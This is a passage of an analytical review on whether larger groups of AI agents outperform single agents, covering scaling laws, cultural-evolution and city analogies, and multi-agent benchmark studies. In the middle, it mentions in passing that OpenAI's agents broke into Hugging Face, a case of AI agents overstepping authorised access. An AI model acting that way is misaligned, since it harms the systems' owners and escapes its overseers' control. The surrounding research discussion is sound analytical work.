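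A rough comparison across models also suggests that newer models gain more from working in groups. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a BrowseComp score of 83.7 per cent for one agent and 86.6 per cent for several, so the group eliminated about 17 per cent of the failures. The best arrangement of agents eliminated 27 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 44 per cent for Mythos 5. But Anthropic changed the test between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the groups may have differed in size and budget, and a higher score is not the same as a higher λ.

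The kind of work may matter as much as the training. Understanding AI cites a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress. AI research fits that description, so its λ could lie above Ord's range. Naam replies that how well agents can divide a problem may depend on the problem's structure, in which case training would help only up to a point.

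Training affects the three kinds of loss differently. Training agents to report what they have tried and ignore irrelevant messages would reduce duplicated work, and training them to make more varied attempts would improve the best of N. Neither would shorten a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last. If training raised λ to 0.9, ten thousand agents would do the work of about 4,000 on a job that divides completely. On a job with 5 per cent serial work, they would still finish at most 20 times faster than one agent, unless each agent also became faster at the serial steps.

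## The case that a large group becomes a different kind of system

Naam and Ord both measure a team by how many single agents it is worth. Other researchers think this measure stops making sense for large groups. They think agents that specialise, argue with one another and keep a shared memory can do things that no number of separate agents could, just as a court can settle a case that a crowd of lawyers can't.

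### Intelligence as a social product

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make this case most fully in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. All three work with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, and Evans is also a sociologist at the University of Chicago. They reject the idea of a "singularity" in which one machine mind improves itself without limit. Each earlier intelligence explosion, they write, came from a new social unit of thinking, not from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlived their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe.

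They expect the next unit to combine eight billion people with, eventually, trillions of agents. An agent with a hard problem would start copies of itself, give each a different part and combine the results, and a copy that got stuck could do the same. They do not think the usual way of correcting a model, in which people rate its answers much as a parent corrects a child, can extend to billions of agents. At that scale, they argue, developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom, for example, works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined roles, whoever fills them.

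The computer scientist Nick Jennings developed part of this idea long before language models. In *On agent-based software engineering* (2000), he proposed describing a system of agents at a "social level", in terms of roles, obligations and organisational relationships, without describing how each agent works inside. He also warned that engineers often can't predict what the whole system will do from its components. They can make it more predictable by fixing its structure and limiting how agents interact, but he noted that this also limits its power.

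An older source is *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held that a mind consists of many small processes, each too simple to need any thought, which produce intelligence when they join "in certain very special ways". Ananthaswamy (2026) returned to the book in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. But Minsky's processes can't think and a language model can, so the largest step in his theory, from no intelligence to some, has no counterpart when capable agents form a group. His theory also depends on how the parts are arranged, so even a thousand of them would not make a mind if they were arranged badly.

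In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, an opinion piece for TIME, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2026) makes the broader claim that the frontier of AI lies in what a "colony" of models "can accomplish together", not in what each can do alone. That would also be true if more agents only added labour, since a hundred builders can put up a house that one could not finish in a lifetime. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay written with Harry Law, Bariach (2026) applies the idea to safety and argues that making each model well behaved will not be enough once models work together.

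### Signs of it in today's systems

Evans and his co-authors offer some evidence from AI itself, drawn from an earlier study with their colleagues. They found that the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out before answering resembles a discussion, with questions and checks between different points of view. Developers had not trained the models to do this, and rewarding correct answers was enough to produce it. When the researchers prompted and amplified the discussion, accuracy on hard problems improved, which suggests that the discussion helps cause the models' success.

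The result supports the idea that good reasoning resembles a debate, but it is weaker support for large groups, because a single model produces every side of the debate. If one model can do that alone, a developer needs separate agents only for tasks too big for one model, such as those with more text than fits in its working memory or more work than it can finish in time.

Evans and colleagues' other example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which they call an embryonic glimpse of agent societies. Ramos collected early reactions to the site in the newsletter *Emergent Behavior*, where the economist Alex Tabarrok says that the emerging superintelligence is a network and not a machine. Ramos also quotes David Holtz of Columbia University, who analysed the site's conversations and found that 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply and that no conversation went more than five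 levels deep. He compared it to 6,000 bots "yelling into the void". Holtz studied the site when it was very new, but his results show why researchers have to measure interaction, and not just count agents, if interaction is what makes a group different.

### Cavemen with a library

Noam Brown of OpenAI told Latent Space that today's AIs are like cavemen, who had the same anatomy as people now but didn't build nuclear reactors or put anyone on the moon. He attributes the difference to billions of humans cooperating and competing over thousands of years. He thinks that if billions of AIs did the same and built up a civilisation, they could produce things far beyond what today's AIs can.

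The comparison involves both the number of agents and the time over which knowledge accumulates. A group of 10,000 agents working for 88 hours is large but has little time to accumulate knowledge. Brown's later opinion that multi-agent work deserved less than a tenth of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is therefore consistent with his prediction. A fair test would let agents work for months, with each new batch starting from the previous batch's best results.

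The comparison also leaves out what models have already learned from human civilisation. Evans and colleagues describe a model's parameters as a compressed residue of human communication. Unlike a caveman, who could not read Newton, a language model has learned from centuries of physics before its first conversation. Each model therefore already has part of the gain from having a civilisation. The remaining gain would come only from the knowledge that agents add, and nobody knows how large it is.

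Competition also may not improve agents the way it improved earlier game-playing programs. Programs for the board game Go became far better than people by playing against themselves, but Brown explained in the same interview that this depends on Go having two players, with whatever one wins the other loses. In such games, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In other settings, he said, that defensive strategy stops being useful, and the same kind of self-play in mathematics would produce very strange behaviour.

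### The human brain

Brown's argument assumes that the individual brain changed little while civilisation grew. A related question is whether the brain itself became a new kind of system when it reached human size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts brain cells by dissolving tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. She found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, which she describes in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) as a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

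"Linearly" here refers to mass. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another weighs about 11 times as much, whereas a rodent brain with ten times as many weighs about 35 times as much. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Humans therefore share their advantage over rodents with all other primates, and their only advantage over other primates is having more neurons. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and that its ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to those elsewhere is not the highest among primates.

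The total number of neurons can't be all that matters. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the elephant's specialised senses and movements, and its cerebral cortex had only about a third as many neurons as ours.

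Some older measurements suggest that the human brain also changed its proportions. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann in which the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But a 2016 study by Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and others, covered in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, found that the prefrontal share of neurons did not grow during human evolution. The two measures differ, since a region can take up more space without holding a larger share of the cells.

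On balance, these counts favour smooth growth, but they measure the brain's parts and reveal little about what it can do. Humans are the only primates to have written law codes, yet their neuron count follows the same rule as other primates'. Either a threefold increase in neurons made new abilities possible, or much of the difference came from language and culture. The counts don't show which is true, just as a smooth loss curve doesn't show when a model will learn addition. A brain is also more like one large model than a group, since its neurons develop together as one system and can't work apart.

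The second explanation would help the social view, but one of that view's supporting claims is in doubt. Evans and colleagues state that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat. This is the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet, but not group size, predicted brain size.

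### When a population is too small

The best-known argument for a threshold in human culture comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel introduces Henrich's work through the example of European explorers who starved in places where foragers had lived well for thousands of years. The explorers had ordinary human brains but lacked local knowledge, such as how to remove the cyanide from cassava, a process with so many steps that no one person is likely to discover it by trial and error.

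Henrich set out his model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, because learners make mistakes. Copies also vary, by an amount that depends on β, and an occasional learner does better than the teacher. The next generation then copies the best of the new N. With the particular distribution of errors that Henrich assumed, the average change in skill per generation is

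Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from picking the best of N attempts, and it grows only with the logarithm of N. The two cancel at a population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

With α = 5 and β = 1, the threshold is about 83 people. A population of 50 loses about half a unit of skill per generation, and one of 100 gains about 0.18. If copying is harder and α is 7, the threshold rises to about 616. The rate of change rises smoothly through zero as a population grows past the threshold, but a group slightly below it loses its skill over many generations, while one slightly above it keeps improving.

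Best-of-N selection, which gave poor returns in teams of agents, can therefore produce a threshold when it must offset a steady loss. The loss might be much smaller for agents, which can copy a file exactly. With α at zero, the formula gives a threshold below one, so even a single agent would not get worse. Agents that misread or badly summarise one another's notes lose something at each step, but nobody has shown that Henrich's formula fits them.

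Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and they used roughly two dozen kinds of tools, far fewer than people on the mainland used. Archaeologists have found bone tools in the older layers but none from the past few thousand years. The islanders had also stopped eating fish. Henrich concluded that isolation had left too few people to learn from, so the hardest skills had slowly disappeared.

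Powell, Shennan and Thomas extended the model in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009). They simulated many small groups that exchange members, and found that complex skills accumulate when groups are dense enough or people move between them often enough. Symbolic objects and complex tools became established in western Eurasia about 45,000 years ago, but many had appeared in southern Africa some 45,000 years earlier and then vanished. From genetic data, Powell's team estimated that population density was similar in the two regions at those two times. The model could therefore explain this pattern without any change in the brain.

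Critics dispute both cases. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' simple tools suited the way they lived, and that differences between hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues argue that both models link population to culture only under implausible conditions and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic record. If most people learn from their parents, for example, the best toolmaker in a region has much less influence than Henrich's model assumes.

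Two other studies suggest that larger groups are better at keeping what they know. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania and found that the larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. In a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, groups of 2 to 16 people played a computer game about making tools, and larger groups were better at keeping a complex design. Neither study found a critical size, so the threshold remains a prediction of the models.

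### Cities

Evans and colleagues end by describing intelligence as "growing like a city". They refer to an 1857 essay by the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who described progress as a change from uniform parts to varied ones. They give no figures, but researchers have measured how cities grow.

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues compared cities of different sizes by fitting Y = Y₀N^β, where N is a city's population and Y is its total of the quantity measured. For many social and economic quantities, β was about 1.15. Doubling the population then multiplies output by 2^1.15, or about 2.2, and raises output per person by 11 per cent. A city of ten million would produce about twice as much per person as one of 100,000. In the United States the exponent was 1.27 for new patents and 1.16 for serious crime, so harms as well as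 benefits grew faster than population. For road surface in Germany it was 0.83, so larger cities need less road per person.

Bettencourt derived similar exponents from a simple theory in 2013. Suppose a city's output depends on how often its N people meet, and that the space they move in, mostly streets, grows as N^(5/6) because larger cities are denser. Each person then meets others at a rate proportional to N/N^(5/6), or N^(1/6). The total across all N people therefore grows as N^(7/6), an exponent of about 1.17.

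This growth is faster than proportional but has no threshold. One formula covers towns and megacities, so a planner with data on small cities could forecast the output of large ones. In the sense used here, cities do not change regime as they grow, even though a metropolis has specialised hospitals and stock exchanges that a town lacks.

The measurements are also less certain than the formula suggests. The statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed American data in 2011 and found that logarithmic growth in output per person fitted about as well as a power law. City size explained little of the variation between cities, and he attributed what remained to specialist industries that cluster in large cities. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues found that the exponents for England and Wales depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary, and that many are close to 1.

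Agents differ from city dwellers in ways that matter for the exponent. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (2019), a study of Sweden, attributes part of the higher pay in large cities to the able workers who move there. A developer who adds copies of one model gains no abler workers. Communication also takes up more of an agent's capacity than a city dweller's, because each message an agent reads uses tokens that it could have used for its own part of the job. Chan and colleagues' exponent of 1.38 for software research is higher than even the 1.27 for patents in cities, so the urban evidence gives it little support.

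### Smart groups and smart members

If a group is more than its members, its performance should depend on something besides their individual ability. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), which Evans and colleagues cite. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in scores. Psychologists find a similar pattern in individuals and call it general intelligence.

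The group factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence or with that of the most intelligent member. It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups whose members shared the conversation more evenly. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women in the study did better on the photograph test.

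Later studies reached conflicting results. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women made a group better. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and found little support for a general group factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

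Whoever is right, these studies compare groups of similar size. They can show that one team of four works better than another, but not what happens when a team grows to four thousand. They are more relevant to how to organise agents. In Anthropic's tests, for example, three peers worked faster than a lead agent with helpers, although all were copies of one model.

### Three separate claims

The social view combines three claims about large groups: their output grows *faster than their size*, they are *different in kind* from their members, and this difference appears *abruptly* at some size. The human cases show that a group can have any of these properties without the others.

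| Case | More than proportional | Different in kind | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A growing city | Yes, though the exponent is disputed | Yes, it gains specialised trades and institutions | No |
| Henrich's model | No, the gain from numbers is logarithmic | No, everyone follows the same rule at every size | Yes, in whether skill survives in the long run |
| A court | No, twice as many judges hear at most about twice as many cases | Yes, no single member can hold a trial | No |

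The first claim is the easiest to test with agents, and it has little support so far. More-than-proportional output requires λ above 1, but estimates for today's teams lie between 0.5 and 0.7.

The second claim is easy to satisfy. McKenzie defines emergence as novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and points out that nobody has established whether discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it. By that definition, three agents that take a majority vote have a new property, since one agent can't have a majority. The claim becomes more interesting if the group follows rules of its own, so that an observer can predict what it will do from its roles and procedures without knowing much about the agents. Someone could test this by putting a different model into each role, as a court replaces its judges, and checking whether the group still behaves the same way.

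Biology has a stricter standard. Evans and colleagues place AI in the series that Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith called the major evolutionary transitions, such as the step from single cells to animals. In many of these transitions, parts that once reproduced alone could afterwards reproduce only within the larger whole. A liver cell, for example, can't live on its own. A developer can take any agent out of a group and run it alone, so today's groups have not made that kind of transition.

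The third claim, that the change is abrupt, matters most for planning. If output grows faster than the number of agents, a planner can still extend the curve and get a higher forecast. If a group becomes different in kind but changes gradually, tests on groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents should reveal the new behaviour while it is still weak. Only an abrupt change would make those tests misleading, and among the human precedents, only the population models predict one.

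## Whether a team can become too large

Under the rules that Ord and Naam use, the hundredth agent may add almost nothing, but it never makes the team worse. A planner who adds it risks only the cost of running it. Some theory and experiments suggest that a team can instead improve up to a certain size and then decline. A planner who extrapolated from the rising part of that curve would predict improvement where the team gets worse.

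### How extra agents can reduce output

In 1993 the computer scientist Neil Gunther pointed out that coordinating the extra units in a large system can take more work than those units contribute. He extended Amdahl's law with a cost that grows as the square of the system's size, as explained in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), which applies the same reasoning to groups of robots. His universal scalability law gives the output of N workers relative to one:

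C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

The parameter a measures waiting, as when several agents queue for one test server. The parameter b measures pairwise coordination, the work of keeping each worker consistent with every other. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives examples from computing. Searches that only read data involve neither waiting nor coordination, tasks that lock a record make other tasks wait, and machines with separate copies of the same changing data need pairwise coordination. Agents that edit one program together need similar coordination, since a change by one can make the others' knowledge of the program out of date.

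If b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a as the serial share. *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) notes that Amdahl's law has no maximum, whereas the full law does. Turning the formula upside down shows why:

1/C(N) = (1 − a)/N + (a − b) + bN

The left side is the time a team needs for a fixed job, as a fraction of the time one agent needs. As the team grows, the first term on the right shrinks because more agents share the work, but the last term grows because each agent must coordinate with more colleagues. The total is smallest when N = √((1 − a)/b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.001, the best size is about 31 agents.

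| Agents | Waiting only (b = 0) | Each coordinates with all the others | Each coordinates with at most five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.95 | 17.9 |

In the third column, a hundred agents do less work than ten, and a thousand do less than one working alone. Gunther calls output beyond the peak "retrograde" in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008). The last column keeps the same b but limits each agent to five partners, and the decline disappears. A company with a hundred agents and many separate jobs could also avoid the decline by forming ten teams of ten, which together would do the work of 65 agents. In this model, the decline comes from requiring all hundred agents to coordinate with one another.

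The same formula describes the rise and the fall, so the peak isn't a regime change. A planner who knew b could predict the peak from small teams. But b is hard to measure in small teams, because pairwise coordination lowers output by only 2 per cent at five agents and 6 per cent at ten. For example, Anthropic's three-agent team reached its target score 1.8 times as fast as one agent. That result fits a = 0.33 and b = 0, which would mean that adding agents never slows the team, but it fits a = 0 and b = 0.11 equally well, which would make three the best size.

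*On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) points out that Gunther's law can't produce the fractional exponents found in cities. The law is therefore also an alternative to Ord's exponent rather than an explanation of it. It describes only how much work gets done, but a team of language models can also decline by giving worse answers.

### One agent against three

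Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with several kinds of team. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, up from 180 in the first. It combines nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five arrangements:

- *single*: one agent does the whole task
- *independent*: three agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them
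- *centralised*: an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work
- *decentralised*: three agents debate as equals
- *hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another

The researchers gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools, and say they matched the total reasoning budget at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. Their own figures cast some doubt on this, because single agents and hybrid teams succeeded about equally often, yet single agents had about five times as many successes per token. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses are more striking and their gains less so.

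The table orders the benchmarks by the single agents' average score. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35 to 63 per cent counts as 81 per cent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +81% | +57% |
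| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | +6% | −11% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third studies a firm's operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In PlanCraft, however, each step depends on the last. A single agent makes a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing the diorite and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Their messages used up tokens they needed for planning.

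Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, taken from records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of mistakes. The failure rate rose by a factor of only about 1.2, from 53 per cent of tasks for single agents to 63 per cent for independent teams. The 17.2 figure is also hard to interpret because the agents in independent teams never exchanged messages. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between teams, error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

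### The 45 per cent figure

Kim and colleagues found that coordination stopped paying once a single agent scored above about 45 per cent. They got this figure from a regression, a formula fitted to all the configurations. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the formula makes the benefit of a larger team proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The benefit falls steadily as P rises and reaches zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45 per cent. It is therefore not a threshold in the sense used here, since the same straight line applies on both sides.

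The study also does not locate the crossing point precisely. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 estimate were exact, the benefit could reach zero anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it.

The slope is in doubt too. Its p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern this strong if none existed, is 0.004 in the ordinary calculation but 0.105 in a stricter one, which allows for results on the same benchmark tending to be similar. The researchers call this saturation their most robust finding, but the p-value of 0.004 they cite under the stricter method belongs to another term in the formula. That term shows only that scores are higher on tasks where single agents also do well.

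Some results support the general pattern. On the two software benchmarks, the rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers also tested three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone, and its best team improved on that by 7 per cent. Two Gemini 3 models scored 36 and 34 per cent alone, and their best teams improved on that by 39 and 41 per cent. But the formula predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, and it was best for none of them.

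The kind of task seems to matter more than the single agent's score. A single agent scores almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet the best team gained 81 per cent on Finance Agent and 2 per cent on Terminal-Bench. A company that used a single-agent score of 45 per cent as a cut-off would wrongly expect large gains on Terminal-Bench and might miss the small gain on WorkBench.

Most of this evidence also compares one agent with three, so it can't show whether a team of fifty is too large. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried one, three, five, seven and nine agents. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

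They also fitted a curve in which the number of reasoning turns grows roughly as the team's size to the power 1.72, close to the square in Gunther's law. They conclude that, under a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each agent too little capacity for reasoning. That is plausible when the agents share only 4,800 tokens. But Anthropic allowed each agent in its web-research teams a million tokens, and the limit on team size could be much higher with that budget.

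### Groups that split into camps

The peak at 16 agents comes from *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026). The game uses 28 flags made of stripes and triangles, and each agent sees a rectangle covering one sixteenth of the hidden flag. In the experiment on group size, all the agents were copies of GPT-4o. At each step, one agent told another which country it favoured and why, in one sentence. Each agent could remember at most eight messages. The researchers ran about 40 games at each of six group sizes and measured the average share of agents who ended with the right country.

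The table shows how the games ended at four of the sizes. The ranges reflect stricter and looser definitions of consensus and of a split. The remaining games ended with more scattered answers.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split between rival countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
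| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Groups of four agreed on the right country as often as groups of 16, so the peak appears in the average share of correct agents but not in this column. The later decline is also uncertain. With 40 games, a share near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could explain much of the 12-point fall between 16 and 128 agents. The change in how groups failed is much clearer. Small groups often agreed on a wrong answer, while large ones split between answers.

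Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the split to differences in what agents can see. Suppose the hidden flag is France's. A rectangle containing blue rules out Peru, whose flag is red and white, but a rectangle showing only red and white could come from either flag. Their model has three types of agent. Some have evidence that favours the true country, some have evidence for a rival, and the rest are unsure. The first two types keep their view whatever they hear, while unsure agents copy others.

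In one version of the model, 29 per cent of agents have evidence for the true country and 16 per cent for the rival. A group of four has a 25 per cent chance of containing nobody with evidence for the truth, so it can easily settle on a wrong answer. In a group of 128, about 37 agents firmly support the truth and 20 firmly support the rival. If unsure agents copy both sides without bias, support for the truth settles at about 65 per cent and the group never agrees.

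This explains the split but not the peak. With unbiased copying and fixed shares of evidence, the average share of correct agents never falls as the group grows. The model produced a peak only when the researchers used the evidence measured in each game, and that peak came at 32 agents instead of 16.

Together, 128 rectangles give more information about the flag than 16 do, but the large groups fail to combine what their members know. The rules of the game make this difficult, since an agent in a group of 128 remembers messages from at most eight others. Pavlova and Tanaka also tested groups in which agents could see everyone's guesses, or in which a manager collected reports, but only with eight agents. When everybody could see the guesses, instructions to take them more seriously raised the share of correct agents from 54 to 81 per cent.

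Whether a large group does worse also depends on which mistakes matter. Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split among agents can be less dangerous than a false consensus, because some agents still hold the right answer. Someone who would act on any unanimous answer might therefore prefer 128 agents to four, even if the larger group reaches unanimity in fewer games.

### A thousand agents without a collapse

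Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, reported that performance rises and then levels off, without falling, as a team grows. They arranged agents based on GPT-3.5 in networks of 1 to 64 nodes. An agent at each node produced a piece of work, such as a program or an answer, and a critic agent on each link told the next agent how to improve it. A 64-node network with every pair of nodes linked has 2,016 links, so it contains 2,080 agents.

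Average quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The researchers fitted a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

f(V) = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log V − α))) + δ

Here V is the number of nodes, and the four Greek letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of network. Most kinds of network levelled off at around a hundred agents. The researchers suggest that larger networks improve because their critics raise rarer problems that smaller networks miss.

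The design avoids much of the overhead that produces Gunther's peak. Agents pass on only their finished work, not the discussion behind it, so in a fully linked network the text the last agent has to read grows in proportion to the number of nodes instead of its square. However, at the default size of about four nodes, networks with some links removed at random scored slightly higher than fully linked ones and took about half as long. Qian and colleagues suspect that too many links overload agents with information.

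The S-shaped curve is weaker evidence against a decline than it looks, because a logistic curve with these constants can't rise and then fall, and the researchers fitted its four constants to only seven network sizes. Results also varied by task. On the programming test HumanEval, a single model reasoning step by step scored 61 per cent, while the default networks scored between 37 and 55 per cent. Much of the average gain came from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where the single model scored 35 per cent and the best network 69 per cent. So networks with hundreds of agents can avoid a collapse in average quality, but even a small network can do worse than a single model on a particular task.

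### Task, communication or model

*Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes the evidence on the number of agents as mixed, citing both this S-shaped growth and cases where extra model calls first help and then hurt. The contrast is easier to understand if we separately consider the task, the way agents communicate and the model.

On some tasks, any team is too large. On PlanCraft, where there was little work to divide, every arrangement of three agents did worse than a single agent. By contrast, *MACRO-LLM* (2026) reports that groups of 8 to 32 simulated vehicles all settled into formation within 40 seconds. Larger groups took somewhat longer to synchronise, but performance did not collapse at any size tested.

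When a task mixes easy and hard questions, accuracy can peak and then fall as a team grows, even if the agents never communicate. Suppose copies of a model vote on questions with two possible answers. Each copy is right 85 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of the questions, and 45 per cent of the time on the rest. One copy averages 69 per cent, a majority vote of seven copies averages 75 per cent, and a majority vote of 101 averages only 66 per cent. The first few extra votes correct mistakes on the easy questions, but later ones mainly make the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard questions. A checker that recognised right answers would remove the decline, so this peak also depends on how the team combines its answers.

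How agents communicate has the clearest effect on how large a team can grow before it runs into trouble. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, voting stopped helping at about eight agents, and an older system called AgentVerse often ran into trouble beyond thirty because its agents had too much text to read. Networks whose agents passed on only finished work kept running with more than a thousand. These differences are too large for the limit to depend on the model or the task alone.

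The effect of team size also depends on the model. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) estimates a critical group size for each of several models, above which coordination becomes very unlikely. For the most capable models, this size is far above 200, the study's figure for informal human groups. The Flag Game researchers also found that when an agent's own rectangle clearly identified the country but the messages it received named another, GPT-4o stuck with what it saw, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer. Larger groups of Haiku agents might therefore split less often and agree on wrong answers more often.

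The team size at which performance peaks therefore depends on the task, the model and how the agents communicate, so neither 16 nor 31 is a general limit. Adding agents is most likely to hurt performance when a team has to share a small budget, keep everyone informed of everything, or reach agreement from conflicting evidence. When agents can work separately and pass on only results, the gains from adding more may just shrink, as with Opus 5.5, where teams of ten eventually caught up with teams of a hundred. To find out which case applies, a company would need to test several team sizes with at least two ways of communicating, and give each agent the same budget at every size. Otherwise it can't tell whether a larger team failed because it had too many agents or because each agent had too little time to think.

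## Whether a team can do what one agent cannot at equal cost

A planner can know the best team size for a job without knowing whether the team can do anything one agent can't. If the team only reaches the same result sooner, it adds labour. If it regularly finishes jobs that one agent never finishes with the same resources, the group has an ability its members lack, and tests of single agents won't reveal it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run can't settle the question because nobody gave one agent the same resources, but several research groups have since compared teams and single agents given equal resources.

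### Choosing what to hold equal

A fair comparison must give the team and the single agent the same amount of tokens, money or time. Output tokens measure how much the agents write but leave out the messages they read. Spending covers both and also reflects price differences between models. Equal elapsed time favours the team, since ten agents can write ten times as much in an hour as one.

The results for one model depend heavily on this choice. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to run as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists, which share files and a message board. In training, every copy received the same reward, based on what the whole company had achieved before time ran out.

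On proofs in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one agent scored 23.8 per cent and the company with eight hires scored 39.0 per cent. But the company also produced far more tokens. When the researchers made a lone agent keep working until it had produced as many, it scored 38.8 per cent, so someone paying by the token would gain almost nothing by using the company. The company was faster, though, taking 48 minutes per problem while the lone agent took 132, so it would be much better for someone with only an hour per problem.

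The table gives percentage scores on five of the benchmarks. In the last column, eight agents work without communicating and another copy of the model picks one of their answers.

| Benchmark | One agent | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires | One agent, as many tokens as 8 hires | 8 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
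| BrowseComp-Internal (research) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
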